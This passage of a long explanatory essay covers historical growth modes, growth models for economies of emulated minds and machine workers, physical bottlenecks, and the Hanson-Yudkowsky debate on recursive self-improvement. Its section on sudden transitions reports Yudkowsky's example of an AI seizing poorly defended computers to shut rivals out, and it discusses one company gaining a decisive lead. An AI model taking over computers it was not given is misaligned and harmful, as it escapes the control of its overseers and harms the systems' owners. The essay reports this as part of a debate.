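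The change might be visible sooner in some smaller part of the economy. On Hanson's interpretation, the new mode grows at its fast rate inside the old economy long before it is big enough to show up in the total. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. But we find this pattern in hindsight. In 1750 nobody had a reason to pick out scientific journals, and in 1400 industry wasn't growing especially fast compared with anything else. Computer hardware is the obvious candidate now. Hanson noted in 2000 that it had been doubling every year or two for decades.

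### Continuous acceleration

Some economists doubt that there were separate eras and think growth has simply sped up as the economy got bigger. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth rates in DeLong's series rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy.

The economist Michael Kremer offered a mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor world more output keeps more people alive, who then have more ideas. In its simplest form this gives

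d*Y*/d*t* = *sY*^(1+*B*)

This is the equation from the previous section, with φ equal to 1 + *B*, so output becomes infinite at a finite date if *B* is greater than zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Kremer estimated *B* from population figures at between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the version of his model. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The UN now estimates that population is growing at about 1% a year and that growth is slowing.

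Roodman produced the most careful version. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated the data's deviations from it as error. In his model, a shock such as an epidemic changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC and found that *B* was about 0.55, which means each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047.

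Roodman does not believe this will happen. He takes the infinity to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one simulation he ran, economic activity used up natural resources, and output headed toward an explosion but then fell to zero.

His model also fits two important periods poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than it predicts, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than smooth acceleration would allow. Since 1960, growth has fallen further and further below the model's predictions. Without random shocks, an economy that follows the equation explodes after 1/(*Bg*) years, where *g* is its current growth rate. An explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth of more than 6% a year, but the world economy was growing at less than 4%. Starting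 from the actual rate delays the explosion to about 2070.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the recent steadiness to the demographic transition, in which richer societies came to have fewer children. Kremer's loop broke once extra output stopped producing extra people. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the break to 1960. The loop might restart if machines could do the work of people, since factories can turn output into more machines. In a plain-language companion to his paper, published by Open Philanthropy, Roodman also pointed out that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation.

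Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the two readings have similar implications for this century. Both imply a dramatic acceleration, with the economy reaching fundamental limits fairly soon afterwards, although on Hanson's version it might not reach them until the next century. Karnofsky thought the case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rest on growth modes, because there is no strong reason for a series of modes to follow any particular pattern.

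Hanson's and Roodman's accounts differ more in what we should see before a jump. Sixty years of fairly steady growth is hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration unless something like the demographic transition explains it. Hanson reads it as the middle of a growth era, which will continue until growth suddenly jumps. He expects growth to settle at a new steady rate after the jump, whereas in Roodman's equation it keeps accelerating until some limit stops it.

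### Weak data and disputed eras

Both readings depend on numbers that are partly guesswork. DeLong still describes his longest-run figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026).

The early population figures are the least reliable. Roodman checked the source of Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC and found what looks like an arithmetic error. Multiplying the inhabited area by the population density in that source gives 9.65 million. Roodman wrote to its author, Kenneth Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The figure for two million years ago comes from genetic evidence about how many individuals left descendants alive today, which may be far fewer than were alive at the time.

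This matters for the 250-fold jump, because the doubling time for hunters depends almost entirely on the starting date and population one chooses. If the same growth had taken 200,000 years instead of two million, the number of hunters would have doubled about every 25,000 years, and the jump to farming would have been only about 25-fold.

DeLong's figures for output per person are also doubtful. He took a relationship between income and population growth that held from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War and applied it to the distant past. This gives a rise in average income from $404 to $494 over the first millennium AD, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall, from $467 to $453.

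Much of Garfinkel's (2020) review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is about how well anyone can estimate past growth rates. He mostly compared hyperbolic growth with a simpler story in which the growth rate rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. In the discussion of his review, he said that if growth was not hyperbolic, his best guess was that each earlier era was "a hard-to-characterize mess" with a rough ceiling on how fast it could grow. He thought this more likely than Hanson's neat exponentials.

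Roodman replied there that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals one. The curve reaches infinity for any *B* above zero, so showing that *B* isn't one does not rule out a singularity. Roodman had also checked how much errors in the ancient data could change his result. Scaling the figures up or down, with the largest changes in the earliest periods, kept his median date between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that the date is not very sensitive to errors that all run in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether growth was smooth or jerky, which depends on how each estimate compares with the next.

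He conceded that growth may well have come in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all of them are behind us, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce such episodes. If they do continue, he added, Hanson's approach also leads to a singularity. After an era in which the economy doubles in days or weeks, the next era would arrive almost at once, and the economy would then double in seconds.

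The boundaries between eras are also unclear. Many archaeologists once believed that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago. Hanson's model rules out a revolution then, because it requires smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was fully under way. In Overcoming Bias he welcomed evidence that stone-tipped spears were 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and that people in Jordan had a settlement with village-like artefacts 20,000 years ago. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit Kremer's model of continuous acceleration as well as they fit Hanson's, so they don't help to decide between the two. Roodman left out everything before 10,000 BC in his preferred estimate, partly because he thought language might have changed how growth worked.

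More recently, economists have questioned whether growth within an era is exponential at all. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. That amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so his periods are quite different from Hanson's. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon used Bayesian methods to compare the two patterns in American data and found strong evidence for additive growth, even when they began by assuming it was unlikely.

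If they are right, percentage growth in productivity should fall towards zero until something raises the yearly amount again. Their data cover productivity over a few centuries, not total output over thousands of years, so the finding does not refute Hanson's long-run picture, but it does weaken his assumption that the economy will keep doubling every fifteen years until the next jump. According to The Roots of Progress, Philippon's model treats the breaks as random, with a 0.5% to 1% chance each year. The Roots of Progress objected that this leaves open how often breaks come and how big they are. At those odds, the chance of at least one break in the next century is about 40% to 60%, but the odds do not imply that it would be 60-fold.

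### What could cause the next jump

All of this evidence is about total output, so it can inform a guess about whether growth will jump, how fast and by how much, but not about whether ems or de novo AI would cause the jump. Hanson did not need to choose between them in his 2000 paper. He mentioned forecasts that computers would substitute for most human labour in the 2020s, and left open what kind of software they would run.

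Hanson (1998) had earlier doubted, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, that any one invention could cause such a jump. He argued that a technology would have to raise the return on almost every kind of investment to do so, and that the economy is slow to absorb even something as useful as the computer. He thought the accumulation of all new technologies might bring very fast growth around 2150. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, Finney asked how Hanson could reconcile that doubt with a forecast that uploads or some other computer technology would bring a jump so much sooner.

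According to the essay, about 70% of the world's income pays for human labour, so a machine that could do nearly everything people do would affect almost every investment, whereas cheap energy or space travel would not. This applies equally to an em and to a de novo AI with the same abilities. Hanson picked uploads because AI software had improved so slowly that it might need centuries to match people, while he thought engineers could probably scan and simulate a brain within about fifty years.

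## Growth in an economy of copied workers

A machine that does a person's job could speed up the economy without being any smarter than that person. Factories can make tools quickly, but a new worker needs a childhood and years of training, and extra tools are worth little without people to use them. Hanson (2012) observed in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that somebody with a thousand machines isn't much more productive than somebody with five hundred. If factories could make workers too, a shortage of people would no longer limit the gains from investing in tools.

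Hanson turned this idea into a growth model in September 1998, three months after publishing his doubts that any single technology could cause a jump. His announcement, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), described the machines as "uploads or AIs", so the model covered both paths from the start.

### Hanson's growth model

The revised paper, by Hanson, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for how much an economy can make from its inputs:

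*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is every other kind of capital, including education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. If labour's exponent, α, is 0.25, then 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. The inputs are complements because the equation multiplies them together, so more computers make each worker more productive.

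With machine workers included, labour is *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human workers and *U* is machines able to replace them. *H* and *U* are perfect substitutes because the equation adds them. Machine workers and ordinary computers have the same price per unit, which falls steadily.

At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers spread, and human wages rise with output per person, as they have for a long time. Eventually machine workers become cheap enough for investors to build. After that, no employer will pay a human more than a machine costs for the same job, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

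The economy's long-run growth rate *g* also changes:

- **Without machine workers:** *g* = (*a* + α*n* + γ*c*) / (1 − β − γ)
- **With machine workers:** *g* = (*a* + (α + γ)*c*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is the growth rate of the human population, and *c* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 35%. Without machine workers, the economy grows at 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows at 45% and doubles every 18 months.

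The top of the fraction becomes about five times larger, because labour now gets cheaper at the same rate as computers. The bottom falls by about half, because the economy can now use its output to buy more workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as about ten times faster than today's, and Hanson's result barely meets that threshold.

He also tried some variations:

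| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| Humans keep jobs worth a fifth of labour's original share | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, and α, β and γ are each 20% larger | under 6 months |
| Technology improves with use, and machines take about 4% of labour's share | 13 months |

In the last case, if machines take only slightly more of labour's share, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. A result this sensitive is hard to treat as a forecast, and Hanson based his conclusions on the more stable versions of the model.

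Those versions depend heavily on computers getting cheaper. If *c* is zero, the formula gives growth of only 4.3% with machine workers, compared with 2.9% without them. Growth is this low because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He chose diminishing returns to be conservative. However, he also assumes that new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, which favors faster growth.

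None of the doubling times in the table is as short as a month. Hanson's monthly figure comes from the historical pattern of growth modes, and the model only shows that machine workers could cause some kind of jump in growth. In the paper he supported the model with an early version of that historical projection, which had the economy doubling every one to two years from around 2025, but that hasn't happened.

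### The plateau of human tasks

In the simple model, every job becomes possible for machines at the same time. Hanson also worked out a version in which the human advantage over computers varies by job. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is small, humans do the rest, and computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper.

How fast machines take over jobs depends on how much the human advantage varies from job to job. If jobs are ranked by that advantage, and it is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that output per person is already growing by 22% a year, so the example describes an economy in which a boom has begun.

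In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes the same idea as a landscape. Tasks that machines do best lie under the sea, tasks that humans do best are on high ground, and the water rises as machines improve. So far, improving machines have mostly raised wages. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers lost income, but car designers and machinists gained because they had much more work. But if the water reached a wide plateau, a small further improvement in machines would let them take over a huge number of jobs at once.

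If the cheapest smart machines are emulations, Hanson expects them to become competitive in most jobs at about the same time, because an em has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a human. The timing would still vary somewhat by job, since an em of a lawyer presumably needs about as much hardware as an em of a clerk but replaces a much larger salary. De novo AI could instead be very good at some tasks and very poor at others. In that case, automation would probably spread gradually through the economy for some years before growth jumped.

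Once machines cover the plateau, Hanson gives three reasons for growth to speed up:

- **Workers are quick to make.** Employers can add machine workers as they need them instead of waiting for children to grow up. He thinks this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- **Workers get cheaper as computing does.** The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and most workers would now be computers.
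- **Computing improves faster as people use more of it.** A faster-growing economy buys more computers and spends more on developing them.

The main 1998 model includes the first two effects. The feedback from use to improvement appears only in the unstable variation, so the models are least informative about the effect that could shorten doubling times the most.

### Wages and ownership

In his 2012 talk, Hanson called falling wages a "very robust prediction" that only draconian worldwide intervention could prevent. But fast growth alone does not imply that wages will fall. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, compares the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, and the economy can build enough capital to equip them, wages end up where they started. If the newcomers'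 skills differ somewhat, the total paid to existing workers rises.

Wages fall in Hanson's model because machine workers are perfect substitutes for humans and keep getting cheaper, so humans have to accept lower and lower pay to compete. Trammell and Korinek find that scarce natural resources can also push wages down, since a growing number of workers share the same land. Ems are as close to perfect substitutes as any machine could be, so the prediction of falling wages is stronger for them than for AI with abilities unlike those of humans. If AI complements people even slightly, wages could rise a great deal as machines become plentiful.

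Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services. In Hanson's variation, where such work keeps a fifth of labour's original share, human wages rise with output again, but the economy takes 27 months to double.

Falling wages need not make humans poor if they keep their share of the world's capital. But someone with no property and no saleable skill would do very badly, and the model does not estimate how many people would be in that position.

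### How fast capital pays for itself

A simpler equation shows what monthly doubling would require. Suppose that output can buy every input, including workers, and that buying twice as much of everything doubles output. Trammell and Korinek use an equation of this kind, in which

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Ordinary economy | Copied-worker economy |
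|---|---|---|
| Share of output saved | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Yearly output per unit of capital | 1/3 | 5 |
| Depreciation per year | 5% | ignored |
| Growth rate | 5% a year | 250% a year, compounded continuously |
| Doubling time | about 14 years | about 3.3 months |

The difference arises mainly because a unit of capital produces its own value in ten weeks instead of three years. Higher saving contributes little. To double every month while saving half its output, an economy would need capital that produces its own value in about 22 days. If it saved all its output, the capital could take about six weeks.

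In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a robot might pay for itself in six weeks if it costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour. This doesn't mean that the whole economy could double every month, because the robot earns that much only while human wages stay at $30 an hour, and it also needs a factory to work in, electricity, and materials from a mine.

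Binder instead estimates the growth of the whole economy from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then uses a method developed by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He finds that it would double in about a year without any new technology. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

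Binder's doubling time is close to Hanson's 18 months, though their assumptions differ. Hanson assumes diminishing returns and relies on cheaper computers for fast growth, while Binder holds technology fixed and gets fast growth because industry can make every input it needs. Their agreement makes a doubling time of a year or two fairly credible for an economy that has automated all its work. A doubling time of a month is at least twelve times shorter and would need much better production methods.

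An em economy would differ somewhat from the one Binder describes. In the 2012 talk, Hanson guessed that 80% of ems would do office work in virtual reality, so they would need computers, cooling and power more than robot bodies. That could reduce equipment per worker, but someone would still have to build chip factories, power stations and the machines that go into them.

### Physical bottlenecks

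In his June 1998 paper, Hanson warned that if one input consistently improves more slowly than the rest, it eventually limits the whole process. Nearly free electricity generation, for example, would do little for the economy at first, because most of what consumers paid for electricity went toward delivering it. His later growth model leaves out most such limits.

The economy would have to start from the equipment it has now. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. Binder also expects total production to take several years to double at first. Growth could then be fast despite construction delays.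 Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows six months for structures and a little over one month for equipment, and still finds growth of 0.63 a year, or a doubling about every 13 months. But a six-month wait for each new building would make it much harder for the economy to double every month.

Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. If the economy gave up fossil fuels, he thinks its doubling time would be closer to two years than one. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage would not be nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and more storage would slow growth further. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than a five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. Energy use could therefore double about twelve times before reaching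 that limit, which would take twelve years at Binder's pace but one year at Hanson's. Hanson expects the age of ems to last a year or two, so energy use would have to grow much more slowly than output for the age to last that long.

The supply of land is fixed, so capital and workers would eventually have less of it each. Natural resources now receive under 5% of income. If they always received 5%, each doubling of capital would lower output per unit of capital by about 3%, and twenty doublings would halve it. Land would therefore barely slow a short burst of growth. It would matter more in the long run, when the economy's growth rate would settle at twenty times the rate at which technology improved. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would double about every three and a half years. However, the share of income going to natural resources might rise if the economy could not find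 ways to use them more efficiently.

**Tasks that machines can't do.** Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, because everyone from the other tasks could move to that one. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining task by then. They would have more than four years to do it if production doubled every year, but only about four months if it doubled every month. Ems should face this problem less, because an em with a suitable body could do whatever the person it was copied from could do.

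A million copies of a good engineer can test a million designs side by side, but they can't make a material age faster. Trammell and Korinek consider models in which experiments must be done one after another, so adding researchers eventually stops helping. Fast ems would shorten the thinking between experiments, but the experiments would take as long as before. Binder answers that his calculation assumes no research. That answer works for a doubling time of a year but not for a month, because doubling in a month seems to require new production methods, which people or ems would have to test.

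Adoption might also be slow. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that electricity took 40 years to have its largest effect on productivity. Binder replies that the spread of machine workers would look more like the arrival of skilled labourers than the spread of a new tool. This reply fits ems especially well, since they would already know how to work in an office. Governments could forbid machine workers, but Binder thinks the gains would tempt at least one country to allow them.

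Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Economic data do not yet help much in judging that likelihood. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek reported that growth was not rising and that computers' share of capital was not soaring. They added that these statistics would give little warning if the change began with automated research.

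### Which steps need emulation

In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that the population explosion, fast growth and falling wages would follow from any robots that can be built in factories and copied as software, not only from emulations. The growth models support this, since nothing in their equations depends on where a machine worker's abilities came from.

| Step | Does it need emulation? |
|---|---|
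| Employers train one worker and copy it many times | No |
| The economy uses its output to buy more workers | No |
| Workers get cheaper as hardware improves | No |
| Workers get cheaper as software improves | No, and it is probably easier with de novo AI |
| Human wages fall to the cost of a machine worker | No, but the machine must be a close substitute |
| Machines become competitive in most jobs at about the same time | Not strictly, but emulation makes it much more likely |
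| Most workers have human memories and personalities | Yes |

Growth could be faster on the AI path because developers of de novo AI can redesign the whole system. Hanson treats early ems as black boxes that nobody can take apart or simplify, so their cost would fall mainly as hardware improved. For AI, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power needed for many abilities has halved about every year. If that trend continued, and hardware prices also halved every two years, Hanson's formula would give a doubling time of about six and a half months instead of 18 months. The estimate comes from a period when developers were rapidly expanding their research, so the trend may not last. The cost of an em would also set an upper limit on the cost of a human-level worker, because an employer could switch to AI if it became cheaper.

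## Self-improvement in emulations and in AI built from scratch

In the growth models, machine workers speed up the economy because investors can make more of them, even if no worker becomes smarter. But machine workers could also do research, and some of that research would make later machine workers better or cheaper. How far this self-improvement goes depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

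### An equation for the feedback loop

Suppose a group of AI researchers, running on a fixed set of computers, works on nothing but its own software. Let *S* be the quality of the software, measured by how fast it does research, and let *I* be all the research the group has done so far. A simple model has two parts:

*S* = *I*^*r*

d*I*/d*t* = *S*

In the first equation, software quality rises with accumulated research, and *r* sets how steeply. In the second, better software does research faster, which in turn raises quality further.

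To double *S*, the group has to multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. The group also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Years for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
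|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better. With *r* at 2, the improvement becomes infinite in less than three and a half years, so the model could hold only for a while. With *r* at 0.5, the software improves by the same amount each year, which soon becomes a tiny percentage of what it can already do. Small differences in *r* near 1 also matter a great deal. The thousandfold improvement takes four times as long at 0.8 as at 1.2.

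Yudkowsky's fizzle, combustion and explosion correspond roughly to values of *r* below one, near one and far above it. He gave an argument for each. His argument for a fizzle is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so an AI that put *w* units of work into improving itself might gain only log(*w*). With natural logarithms, a thousand units of work produce a gain of 6.908. If the AI puts that gain back into research, the total gain rises to 6.915 and then barely changes.

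The argument for combustion is that the world is already full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and output has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Yudkowsky argued for an explosion by pointing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". He added that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself.

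The match with the equation is only approximate. Logarithmic returns are worse than any fixed *r* above zero, and Yudkowsky's explosion requires returns that are quick as well as large, so even an *r* of 2 would not produce much of an explosion if the first doubling took a century.

Speed would be the most obvious advantage of ems, but it does not change *r*. If the same researchers ran on computers a thousand times faster, every doubling would take a thousandth of the time, but each would still take 0.71 times as long as the last, or twice as long, depending on *r*. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above one, small improvements amplify each other from one generation of AI to the next. In the paper's simplest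 model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself.

### Do the easy improvements run out?

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Hanson mostly argued that *r* is low. He thought people who expected an explosion imagined an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and assumed that the next 1% is always equally hard to find. If the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, the task gets harder as the engineer gets smarter.

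He gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made chip designers much more productive for decades, yet chips kept improving at about the same rate because the designs had also become harder.

That September, in a message to an online discussion list headed "Re: Human AI to superhuman", Yudkowsky (1998) replied that none of these examples had the right structure. Evolution improved the human brain, but the brain did not then make evolution work better. A "seed AI", his term for a program built to improve its own code, would improve the same system that makes the improvements. He expected its progress to come in sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, because each gain in intelligence either makes enough further gains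 possible to keep the process going or does not.

Hanson replied that past breakthroughs had raised growth rates rather than levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. He also said that if half a dozen great insights accounted for most progress in AI, somebody could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky then wrote out five such insights in about a sentence each and compared them with general relativity, which can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. On the Cro-Magnons, he said that greater intelligence had led to more culture and more people, but not to still greater intelligence.

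Yudkowsky was right that history contains no clean example of the full loop of self-improvement, but this also makes history poor evidence for or against his predictions. He relied instead on his own mental model of how a seed AI would behave. He said he would bet everything he owned that the AI would not follow the simple equation he used to illustrate his point, and he assumed his own projections were flawed like everybody else's.

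It is easier to check whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. This looks much more like Hanson's picture of many small insights. However, a contest to train one small model faster leaves little room for a fundamentally new kind of AI. And because people did the work, the results aren't evidence of what happens when software improves itself.

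### Extendible methods

An argument about how fast improvements come assumes that the method can produce them. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers split Good's argument into separate premises so that readers could see where it might fail. The premises are that people will create human-level AI, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than humans, and that this in turn will lead to AI as far above humans as humans are above ants.

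Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. The second premise requires the method that produced human-level AI to be extendible, meaning that people can improve it to produce something smarter than a human. Chalmers pointed out that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce smarter children. According to The New Atlantis, he did not consider brain emulation extendible either, and thought simulated evolution was the most plausible way to create minds that could make smarter ones.

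Emulation alone would fail the test because improving the scanner only makes the copy more accurate. Once the copy behaves exactly as the original person would, a better scanner adds nothing. Developers of AI built from scratch have no original to match, so they can keep adding computing power, data and better training methods, though nobody has shown that this will raise every kind of thinking above the human level.

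Whether an extendible method leads to an explosion also depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes. The thesis is that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase of δ in intelligence leads to an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If that is exactly right, gains neither shrink nor grow from one generation of systems to the next, which is the boundary between a fizzle and an explosion.

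### What ems could improve

Although a better scan would not make an em smarter, ems would have other ways to get more out of a human mind.

The simplest way to improve an em is to run it faster. At a thousand times human speed, an em does almost three years of thinking in a day. Owners could also run more copies. Both increase the amount of research that ems do, so improvements come sooner, but neither makes the next improvement easier to find. Max More raised a similar doubt in 1998. He observed that the world already has a great many human-level minds, yet cognitive scientists have not yet built a better one. He thought that fast human-level AIs would make little difference without better ideas about what intelligence is.

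Waiting for experiments would slow ems here too, since the computers running software experiments would not get faster just because the researchers did. Copies of one person might also miss the same things. A thousand copies of a brilliant engineer would probably contribute less to a research project than a thousand different brilliant engineers.

Employers could raise quality directly by selecting the best people to copy. If research ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand candidates would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Selection would bring a large gain at the start, because employers could fill every research post with copies of the best person they had found. But each thousandfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, and the world would run out of people to scan.

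Engineers could also reduce the computation each emulation needs. The first cell models might include a lot of detail that doesn't affect behaviour. If engineers could leave out half the calculations, the same computers would run twice as many ems, and those ems could look for further savings. This is a feedback loop, but it ends when only the necessary detail is left.

Finally, researchers could try small edits to the mind itself, such as strengthening one type of connection or imitating a drug's effect without its side effects. Hanson accepted in 1998 that easy changes to uploads could produce spurts of growth. He called these changes low-hanging fruit, which suggests he did not expect the spurts to last.

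Larger changes would be much harder. The scan would record where everything is and the cell models would predict what each part does next, but neither would show what a given circuit is for. The brain's functions did not evolve to be separate, so a change that improved memory might damage something else. Engineers could copy a mind and perhaps change a few numbers without understanding it, much as a programmer can run an old video game without reading its code, but to add a major feature they would first have to work out how the mind works.

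Ems would be far better subjects for experiments than living people. A researcher could save a copy of an em, change one thing, and put the changed and unchanged versions through the same week of work. Because the two started out identical, it would be much easier to tell whether the change had helped. She could also record the activity of every simulated cell, test thousands of changes side by side, and go back to the saved copy if one went wrong. If the ems ran at a thousand times human speed, an effect that takes ten years to appear would show up in less than four days. All of this assumes that an em would agree to the experiments, which it might not, since a changed copy might suffer.

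The developers of today's language models also understand little of what goes on inside them, but they improve the models by trial and error. Perhaps ems could do the same with brains. However, AI developers can change the design and train a new system from scratch, while em researchers would start from a finished adult. To grow a new simulated brain from infancy, they would need models of how brains develop as well as how they work. Once they had those models, the delay would be short, because a fast enough computer could simulate an eighteen-year childhood in about a week. Nobody has the data to estimate *r* for this kind of research.

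### How sudden an em transition would be

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008, in a series of blog posts on whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions by James Miller and by Carl Shulman, who wrote about emulation and hard takeoff. The participants discussed how suddenly machine minds would transform the economy and whether one group would end up far ahead of everybody else, two questions that are easy to confuse.

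For ems, Hanson pointed out that it matters which of the three ingredients arrives last.

If computers are the last of the required technologies to be ready, scans and cell models will already work when the first ems appear, but the ems will be slow or extremely expensive. Since the price of computing falls at a fairly predictable rate, rival firms can estimate when ems will become affordable and prepare, and the change is likely to be gradual.

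If cell models are the last technology ems need, computers that can run ems cheaply will already be on sale when biologists work out how to model the cells. The first team with a working model could rent many computers and run em workers on them almost immediately. It is also hard to predict when scientific discoveries will happen, so there might be very little warning.

If scanners are the last technology to be ready, cheap computers will again already be available, and copies of one good scan could fill them all. But a scanner is large and takes time to build, so other firms would be more likely to notice the project.

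A sudden transition need not leave one group in control. Hanson's doubts that it would started from an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make still better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries at once. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying something like it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help improve each other, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

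Yudkowsky thought the important difference was "recursivity", or how quickly the things a competitor produces become its own inputs. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive but did not make its members smarter. Yudkowsky thought this was why Engelbart had not taken over the world as human brains had.

An em company would be more recursive than Engelbart's team because its product would be engineers, and it could put copies of the best ones to work on the emulation software. Speed would also extend a short lead. If the company's ems ran at a thousand times human speed, a six-month lead over its rivals would give each em 500 years of working time. But if computers were the last required technology to arrive, early ems would be unlikely to run that fast, so a gradual transition would probably also be less concentrated in one company.

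Hanson listed other factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a race gets, and several of them would hold back an em company. It would depend on other firms for chips and electricity, so its suppliers would share in the gains. Its cell models are information, so a departing employee could take them to a competitor. Rivals who used similar scanners and file formats could more easily copy what worked. Yudkowsky replied that some resources cannot be shared the way a design can. An AI that took over poorly defended computers, for example, could keep other AIs from using them.

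### Evidence from AI that does AI research

The only data so far on machine self-improvement come from AI built from scratch. People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full automation, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing.

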